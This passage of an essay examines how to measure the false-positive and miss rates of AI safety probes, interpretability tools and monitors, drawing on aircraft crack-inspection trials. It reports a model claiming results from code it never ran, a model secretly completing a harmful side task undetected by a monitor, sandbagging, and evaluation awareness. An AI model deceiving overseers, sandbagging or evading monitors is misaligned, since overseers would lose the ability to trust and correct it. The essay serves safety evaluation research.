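The most detailed error rates come from a detector with a less ambiguous target. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. This takes very little extra compute, because the model computes those activations anyway. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

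Security experts wrote or labelled many of the examples. The difficult harmless cases include requests to explain a famous data breach or to check code for vulnerabilities, which closely resemble an attacker's questions. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns. They tested the probes on separate data, which included kinds of input missing from the training set: prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, known jailbreaks (wording that gets past a model's safeguards), and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

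The table compares a standard linear probe with the improved probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash when they simply asked it to classify the prompts:

| Test | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False-positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
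| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

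A test using only short requests would have put the linear probe's miss rate at about 14%, but on very long prompts the probe missed almost everything. The probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when there are hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 others score −1 each, the average is still about −1.

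Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. Several of the probes that relied on the highest score raised many false alarms on long prompts, in one case on 82% of them. As a compromise, the improved probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

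Training a probe on the kind of data it lacked also reduces its errors. An ordinary attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts when trained only on short ones. After training on long prompts it missed 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much. It still missed 36% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Developers can fix the weaknesses they have measured, but some prompts will still be of kinds that nobody has tested.

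Kramár and colleagues also combine all the results into one weighted "test error", which is 2.6% for the improved probe. This figure is useful for comparing probes, but it is neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate, and a reader can't tell from it that the probe misses 42% of one type of attack.

The main results come without error bars, and some of the samples seem to be small. Every false-positive rate for the harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were 61 conversations. If so, the improved probe's 11.5% rate represents seven false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 22%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge large uncertainties and decline to recommend one best probe. They also suspect that some apparent mistakes are labeling errors.

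### A million harmless conversations

A false-positive rate that looks low in a paper can be unworkable in a popular product. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false alarms. Suppose there are also 100 deceptive conversations and the detector catches 95 of them. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,095 alarms are then genuine. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours.

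Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would otherwise constantly interrupt ordinary users. A different weighting would have given the same probes different error rates. Developers can also accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false-positive rate.

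Google could reduce false alarms by sending every alarm from the improved probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash and acting only when both agreed. If their mistakes were independent, the false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts would fall to 0.7% × 0.3%, or about 21 false alarms per million prompts. The miss rate on short attacks would rise from 8.6% to about 16%, because an attack would get through if either one missed it. In practice their mistakes probably overlap, since both raise false alarms on harmless questions about security, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms than this.

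Kramár and colleagues tested a combination in which the probe decides the clear cases and refers only the uncertain ones to Gemini. Referring about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

### Strong signals and failed corrections

Detecting a mistake is useful only if someone can act on it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether internal signals could help a model correct its own errors in medical triage. Doctors had judged 144 of the 400 patient cases in the test to be hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, recommended urgent action in only 65 of those, so it appeared to miss 79.

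Probes on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases far better. The best had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning a randomly chosen hazardous case would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model contains nearly all the information it needs but does not use it in its output.

The reported gap of 53 percentage points is the 98% AUROC minus the 45% of hazards that the model caught. This difference has no clear meaning, because an AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds and isn't a share of hazards caught.

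The mix of cases may also have raised the probe's score. Half of the 400 cases were vignettes written by a doctor, and 66% of these were hazardous. The other half were real patient messages, of which only 6% were hazardous. A probe that could only tell the two halves apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual score is much higher, so the probe must have picked up more than that, but separate scores for the two halves would be better evidence of how well it detects hazards.

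Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the activations. Three of their methods used Qwen, while concept steering used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of labelled medical concepts. The table gives the result for each method at the most favourable setting that they highlight:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
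|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| The same with random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations towards those of detected hazards, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| A similar shift, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steering with concepts linked to the hazard did no better than steering with random concepts, so the 17 corrections are what one would expect from disturbing the model in any way. Without the random control, correcting 20% of errors might have looked like modest progress.

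The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. A statistical test had linked 3,695 features to hazards, but setting the 20 strongest to the levels typical of detected hazards changed no output. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. But an intervention that never took effect would also produce zero changes in every condition, including the random control. The result is also weak evidence against autoencoders in general because they trained this one themselves on only about 63,000 tokens, and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, far more than the handful that makes features easy to interpret.

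The shift at layer 23 did best, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time for the random control at the strength in the table. At half that strength, a random shift corrected three missed hazards but lost nine detections, a net loss of six, while the chosen shift had a net gain of ten, so its effect is probably real.

How the researchers counted misses affects all these results. Software searched the replies for urgent phrases and often failed to detect advice in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version raised the measured share of hazards that Qwen caught from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of Qwen's 79 misses were apparently software errors. Basu and colleagues argue that the problem affected steered and unsteered replies equally and so doesn't bias the comparison. That isn't certain, because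 steering that merely changed "contact the patient's doctor" to "call your doctor" would count as a correction.

The study covers two small models and one task, so it can't establish that internal signals are useless for correcting errors. It does show that a high detection score is no evidence that a correction based on the same signal will work. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person, which would only require the probe to detect hazards reliably.

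### What Anthropic's system cards report

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card that describes how they tested it. Some of the safety assessments in these cards now use interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has a section on the model's internal activations.

Anthropic's main tool there was a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. One part writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, but does not explicitly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions. A Claude-based investigator used the tool to look for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed.

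The card lists ten patterns. In one, the model makes something up and internally represents it as invented. For example, in a coding session where it could not run code, it wrote that one strategy had won "in my runs". The tool described the activations at that point with phrases such as "never actually ran it in the session". In another case, the model gave sensible support to a dependent user in a long simulated conversation, while the tool described the exchange as a graded exercise.

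Both descriptions fit the facts, since the model had run nothing and the conversation was a test. But two matches don't give a false-positive rate. To estimate one, Anthropic would need to know how often the tool describes a result as invented when the model did run the code, or a conversation as a graded exercise when the user is real. The section reports no such control, and no miss rate, confidence interval, or count of how often each pattern occurred.

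Coverage is also limited. The investigator examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the analysis provides little evidence about hidden problems in transcripts that looked normal. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model rather than the released version. Anthropic's conclusion that none of the patterns indicates significant misalignment may be right, but readers cannot judge from the published evidence how often such an analysis would miss a serious problem.

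Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic reports behavioural tests in more statistical detail:

| Analysis | Number of cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | Not given | No |
| Automated behavioural audit | About 4,100 investigations per model | Yes |
| Honesty under pressure | 904 prompts | Yes |
| Search for deliberate underperformance | 800 transcripts | No |

Anthropic tests one of its monitors on known misbehaviour. Researchers told Mythos 5.1 to complete a software task and secretly carry out a harmful one as well. The monitor, another Claude model, read the full transcript and looked for anything suspicious. In the setting where Mythos 5.1 was best at hiding, it completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts and did so undetected in about 22% of all attempts, so the monitor missed roughly two in five of the completed harmful tasks. The test was demanding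 because the researchers had searched for instructions that would help the model avoid detection. The card has no equivalent test for the natural language autoencoder.

Later reporting on internal activations is more quantitative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect this recognition to a concrete choice the model makes. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

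These percentages describe how often the tool reports something, which depends on its errors as well as on the model. If its error rates were known, anyone could correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

With a false-positive rate of 30% and a miss rate of 20%, a reported 43% would mean a true share of 26%. With no false positives and a miss rate of 40%, the true share would be 72%. A larger sample of transcripts would not narrow that range. Comparing the models also requires assuming that the tools make mistakes equally often on each.

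cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave even the prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear. The post's other complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that behaves better because it recognizes a test makes the whole behavioural audit look too favourable, however narrow the audit's confidence intervals are.

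## What it would take to measure an interpretability method's error rates

Cracks grow in aircraft metal over years of flying, and an inspector who reports none may have missed one. People who audit AI models face much the same problem. *Nondestructive Evaluation Technology Initiatives Program II (NTIP II)* (Forney, 2006), a history of the US Air Force's inspection research, describes a DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989 after an engine fan disk broke apart. The crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board. Inspectors had reportedly overlooked a crack in the disk at two earlier overhauls.

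Engineers have spent about fifty years learning to measure how often inspections miss cracks. Most of their method would work for interpretability, but it would give a miss rate rather than a safety factor.

### Blind trials on known cracks

To measure a miss rate, engineers prepare metal specimens with cracks of known size, mix them with uncracked ones, and have inspectors examine them all without knowing which are cracked. The inspectors use their normal instruments, such as an eddy-current probe, which creates small electric currents in the metal and detects when a crack disturbs them.

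Inspectors find long cracks more often than short ones, so engineers estimate a separate probability of detection, or POD, for each crack length *a*. Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, compared several formulas for this curve and preferred one based on the odds of detection:

ln(POD ÷ (1 − POD)) = α + β × ln *a*

For one typical combination of structure and inspection method, they give α as −2.9 and β as 1.7, with *a* in millimetres. The formula then gives these probabilities:

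| Crack length | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 2 mm | 15% |
| 5 mm | 46% |
| 10 mm | 73% |
| 20 mm | 90% |
| 40 mm | 97% |

Engineers usually summarize the curve by the crack length that inspectors find 90% of the time. A trial can only estimate that length, and the best estimate is too small about half the time. Engineers therefore quote a larger length, a90/95, calculated so that it would exceed the true length in 95% of such trials.

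The standard American guide to these trials is the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a non-binding handbook also called MIL-HDBK-1823A. It defines the aim of a trial as finding "the largest crack the system can miss", not the smallest it can find. Interpretability papers more often present the most impressive thing a method found.

### "Have Cracks, Will Travel"

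From 1974 to 1978, the US Air Force measured how well its own inspectors performed, in a programme that became known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel" (Singh, 2014, *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift*). Staff from Lockheed-Georgia took fatigue-damaged pieces of aircraft structure to five maintenance depots and 15 air bases, where ordinary inspectors examined them with standard equipment.

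Berens and Hovey report that the inspectors carried out about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks. As many as 107 inspectors examined the same crack. Afterward, the researchers located and measured all the cracks, so they had an answer key that didn't depend on any inspector.

The Air Force schedules inspections on the assumption that inspectors will find any crack above a certain size, but the results showed that they could not. According to Forney, even the flaws that inspectors found only half the time were generally up to ten times that size. A similar study of engine parts, with results by 1984, found a less severe shortfall. Engine specialists then developed a new method for calculating detection rates, and their draft standard eventually became the first version of the handbook, published in 1999.

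The Air Force had trained inspectors, established instruments and written procedures, but it had not learned the miss rate from any of them. Interpretability researchers should expect similar surprises when they test their tools under ordinary working conditions.

Berens and Hovey also found that cracks of the same length could have quite different chances of detection, so the curve is an average. When they simulated repeated trials, the a90/95 values varied so much that Berens and Hovey considered such figures of limited practical use for evaluating inspection systems. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a small error in the detection rate there produces a large error in crack length. In the example above, the detection rate is 90% for a 20 mm crack and reaches 95% only at 31 mm.

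### Designing a trial for model audits

A trial of an interpretability method needs a fault that researchers can define without using the method. Sandbagging is a good candidate because Taylor and colleagues could define it by how much a password raised a model's test score. Lee and colleagues argue that a falsifiable claim about a model's internal causes needs clear criteria for success and failure.

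Researchers would then need a measure of the fault's size. For sandbagging, this could be how many percentage points a model withholds, and for a model that inserts security holes into code, the share of tasks in which it does so. The Department of Defense advises choosing a measure for which faults of similar size produce similar signals, and considers it especially important to define size explicitly for shapeless damage such as corrosion. Two models that each withhold 20 points may do so through very different internal mechanisms, so sandbagging may resemble corrosion more than a crack. The detection curve would still be useful as an average, but it would change with the mix of models in the trial.

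The next step is to build models with and without the fault. Researchers should include faults of many sizes, especially those the method finds only some of the time. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of an online handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate damage, explains that cracks so large that inspectors always find them add very little information. Similarly, a trial using only blatant sandbaggers would give a high detection rate but reveal little about how well the method detects subtle ones.

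The models also have to be independent. AFGROW emphasizes that the sample size is the number of different cracks, not the number of inspections. An inspector who misses one crack in 29 can't examine the same specimens again and count them as 58. The Department of Defense gives the example of a barrel of apples. If five inspectors agree that one apple is red, they know no more about the proportion of red apples in the barrel than one inspector would. Likewise, AuditBench's repeated runs on one model count as a sample of one. Researchers would ideally vary the original model, the training method and the team that plants the fault.

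Making artificial faults realistic is difficult in both fields. According to a Department of Defense handbook, narrow slots cut into metal can show whether an inspection covers the whole part, but not how well it detects real fatigue cracks. Planted behaviours may likewise fail to show how well an interpretability method detects faults that nobody planted. The handbook's ideal is to use parts that developed their flaws in service. For AI, this would mean also testing the method on the few models in which developers discovered an unplanted fault, and checking whether it responds to those faults as it does to planted ones.

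The models without the fault must be prepared as carefully as those with it. If only the faulty models have had extra training, an investigator could identify them by looking for signs of that training. Taylor and colleagues guarded against this by giving their normal models harmless quirks, which also revealed the auditors' tendency to raise false alarms.

Researchers should settle the whole procedure before the trial begins, including the software, the threshold for an alarm and the time allowed for each model. The Department of Defense warns against tuning an inspection to get a high score, and asks for a new trial if anyone later changes the process. Repeating the trial would be inconvenient in a field where tools change every few months, but a miss rate measured with one version of a tool may not apply to the next.

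The investigators should not know which models are faulty or how many are. A separate person should hold the answers, as a test monitor does in an aircraft inspection trial. The Department of Defense considers it unacceptable to test only the best inspector, and recommends choosing several at random from those who would do the real work. It also warns against letting inspectors become familiar with the specimens. This is harder to prevent with AI investigators, because a published answer key may end up in the training data of later models.

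Finally, researchers must count false alarms as well as missed faults, because an investigator who calls every model faulty will never miss a fault. In tests of crack inspection, the Department of Defense recommends at least three uncracked sites for every cracked one, and AFGROW recommends at least two, to prevent guessing and to estimate the false-positive rate.

### How many faulty models are enough

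The simplest trial uses faults of a single type and size. If the method finds all *n* of them, the lowest detection rate that the result supports with 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the same arithmetic that requires 29 coupons for a B-basis value and 299 for an A-basis value. If the method misses some faults, the trial needs more models to support the same rate:

| Faulty models | Misses | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
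|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 37% |
| 10 | 0 | 74% |
| 29 | 0 | 90% |
| 46 | 1 | 90% |
| 61 | 2 | 90% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% |
| 299 | 0 | 99% |

Most published audits are near the top of this table. The behavioural audit by Treutlein and colleagues found all three saboteurs, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The same limit would apply to an audit that used interpretability.

Researchers have to choose the number of models and the permitted number of misses in advance. If they planned to test 29 models, and added 17 more to reach 46 after the method missed one, the method would get a second chance to pass, and the stated 95% confidence would be too high.

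A small trial can also reject a good method. A method that truly finds 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 faults in a trial. A method that finds 99% will fail the same trial about a quarter of the time. A developer therefore learns less from failing a small trial than from failing a large one.

Measuring the false positive rate requires similar sample sizes. The Department of Defense recommends at least 100 opportunities for a false alarm when the required rate is below 1%. That is enough to reveal a high rate, but it can't show that the rate meets the requirement. Even with no false alarms in 100 opportunities, the true rate could still be almost 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% would take 299 opportunities without a false alarm.

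The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 cracked sites to estimate a whole curve if inspectors only report whether there is a crack, and at least 40 if the instrument also measures signal strength. According to AFGROW, the figure of 60 rests partly on subjective judgement. Interpretability tools that give a score, such as probes, might also need only the smaller set, but investigators who end with a yes-or-no verdict would need the larger one.

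These numbers are easy to reach when each trial is a prompt. A company testing a probe for cyberattack requests can write 299 of them, provided they aren't all variations on a few templates. Reaching these numbers is much harder when each trial requires a separate model.

### A rough cost

No public estimate of the cost of such a set seems to exist, but a rough one is possible. In the sandbagging game, auditors spent 160 person-hours on five models, or 32 hours each. Suppose that building a faulty model and verifying its fault takes another 40 hours, and building a normal one takes eight. Suppose also that labour costs $150 an hour and that computing costs $1,000 per model, including failed attempts. With three normal models for each faulty one, the totals are:

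| Aim of the trial | Faulty models | Normal models | Person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a 90% detection rate, with no misses | 29 | 87 | 5,600 | $1.0 million |
| Estimate a curve | 60 | 180 | 11,500 | $2.0 million |
| Support a 99% detection rate, with no misses | 299 | 897 | 57,400 | $9.8 million |

The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. Auditing accounts for two-thirds of the hours, so using an AI investigator could reduce the human hours by more than half, but the trial would then measure the AI's performance instead of that of human auditors. The estimates also assume models of moderate size that researchers can retrain cheaply. Error rates measured on these models may not apply to the largest ones, so a developer would have to repeat at least part of the trial on those.

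Finding enough different faults may be a bigger obstacle than money. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 different behaviours, and a trial with 29 independent faults would need about twice as many behaviours. For the 99% trial, researchers would have to think of 299 faults that differ in ways that matter, or show that different versions of the same fault are nearly independent. Probably no one could do either today for a category as broad as deception.

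A single company could afford the smaller trials, but it would make more sense for several to share a set of models, as manufacturers share material data through NCAMP, with an outside body keeping the answers secret. Each use reveals something about the models, so the organizers would have to keep replacing them.

### Could a detection rate provide a margin?

The safety margin in crack inspection is in the time between inspections. AFLCMC's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), a US Air Force bulletin, quotes the rule that this time must be at most half of what a crack needs to grow from the smallest detectable size to the size that would cause failure. If that growth takes 8,000 flight hours, inspectors must check at least every 4,000. If they miss a crack just above the detectable size, they should then have another chance to find it before it becomes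 dangerous.

This calculation requires a critical crack size and a prediction of how fast cracks grow. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of either for deception. A model's weights normally stay the same after release, and a fault may appear suddenly in the next round of training. If some faults do grow gradually during training, developers could examine intermediate versions of the model in a similar way, but they would first have to measure how quickly those faults develop.

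A regulator can't multiply a detection rate by 1.5 either, since 90% would become 135%, but could divide the permitted miss rate by 1.5, reducing it from 10% to 6.7%. A method would then have to find 44 faults out of 44 instead of 29 out of 29. This would protect against a narrower range of problems than a load factor does. A stronger wing can survive an unexpectedly large load whether it comes from a storm or a pilot's mistake, but finding more of the sandbaggers in a trial gives no assurance that a method will detect a different kind of fault.

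For a fault with a meaningful size, a margin similar to the structural one is possible:

margin = smallest harmful size ÷ largest size the method might miss − 1

Here "might miss" means the a90/95 value for the fault. Suppose a developer decides that a model could wrongly pass a safety threshold if it scored at least 20 percentage points below its true ability on a biology test, and a trial gives an a90/95 of 10 points. The margin is 20 ÷ 10 − 1 = 1.0, so the method can detect faults half as large as the smallest harmful one. The developer could require a larger margin for a tool with a shorter track record.

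This works only if larger faults are both more harmful and easier to find, as is true of cracks. A model that behaves badly in response to one secret phrase might do so in one conversation in ten million. That fault is tiny when measured by frequency, but it could do enormous harm.

The remaining risk also depends on how common the faults are. For cracks, Berens and Hovey calculate the probability that a structure contains a crack longer than *a* and that the inspection misses it:

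*H*(*a*) = ∫ (1 − POD(*x*)) × *f*(*x*) d*x*, for all lengths *x* above *a*

where *f*(*x*) describes how common each crack length is. With the detection curve in the table above, a structure whose cracks had a median length of 25.4 mm had a 2% chance of containing a missed crack longer than 25 mm. When the median length was half that, the same inspection left almost no chance of one.

The equivalent calculation for an AI model would start from the chance that it has the fault at all. Suppose that chance is 10% and a method has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the method's miss rate is 10%, a clean result reduces the chance of a fault to about 1.2%. If the only evidence is that the method found the fault in three tests out of three, its miss rate could be as high as 63%, and the chance of a fault after a clean result would be 6.9%. The initial 10% would usually be a guess, which is another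 reason not to rely on one audit.

### When a method is untested

When nobody has tested an inspection in a particular application, Air Force engineers have to use cautious default crack sizes from AFLCMC's bulletin. A group of specialists agreed on these sizes after reviewing inspection studies. For an inspector moving an eddy-current probe by hand over flat aluminium, the default a90/95 is a crack 0.250 inches (6.4 mm) long, or 0.200 inches if the inspector guides the probe with a straight edge. Anyone who wants to assume a smaller size normally has to justify it with a trial.

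Interpretability could have a default based on the same principle. Until a method has passed a trial on a given type of fault, anyone making a safety argument would assume that the method misses every fault of that type. Researchers could still use it to look for problems, and a fault it found would count once they had confirmed it, but a clean result would not be evidence that the model was free of that type of fault. This is stricter than the fitting factor, which lets a manufacturer compensate for an untested joint with 15% more strength. The difference is reasonable because engineers have long experience of how joints fail, and there is no comparable record for deception probes.

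Lowering the alarm threshold would be a weaker substitute. It helps if the method gives faulty cases slightly higher scores than normal ones, though it also causes more false alarms. If the method doesn't respond to the fault at all, no threshold will separate faulty cases from normal ones. The linear probe that missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts came close to not responding at all.

Adding independent evidence is more promising. If a probe and a behavioural audit each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But if a model can detect that it is being tested, both might miss the same faults, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 20%. The safest approach is to run a trial of the combination as a single method. Where that isn't possible, a developer could at least require a second safeguard that would probably fail for different reasons,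 such as limits on what the model can do without human approval.

### How reliable does interpretability need to be?

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for faster progress on interpretability. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he set the company a goal of reliably detecting most AI model problems by 2027.

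If "most" means more than half, finding five problems out of five would be enough statistically, because it would support a detection rate of at least 55% with 95% confidence. But the five would have to be a random sample of the problems that models have, and nobody has a list to draw from. Anthropic would also have to define "reliably". The analysis of internal activations in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives no miss rate, so it can't show how close the company is to the goal.

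Amodei has since put more emphasis on time and on other safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The decision to hold a model back depends on the interpretability method's error rates, because the developer has to decide which alarms justify a delay.

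Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about reliability. In a 2025 post written in a personal capacity, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. He had once believed it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. His disagreement with Amodei is narrower than the title suggests. Nanda wrote the post to refute the claim that only interpretability could reliably detect deception, then added a note acknowledging that Amodei's essay had not explicitly made that claim.

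Later in 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. The researchers would start with specific safety problems, try simple methods first, and judge their progress on tasks with measurable results, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The company's probes for cyberattack requests, which have published error rates, fit this approach. But a programme built around measurable tasks may neglect problems that still lack a good test, including strategic deception.

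Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts both concern how many faults interpretability would catch that other methods miss. A trial could measure this by giving one group of auditors only behavioural tests and another group both behavioural tests and interpretability tools. It would have to be larger than a trial of one method. If behavioural tests found 80% of faults and adding interpretability raised this to 90%, researchers would need about 200 faulty models per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having both groups audit the same models could reduce that number, as long as neither group learned what the other had found.
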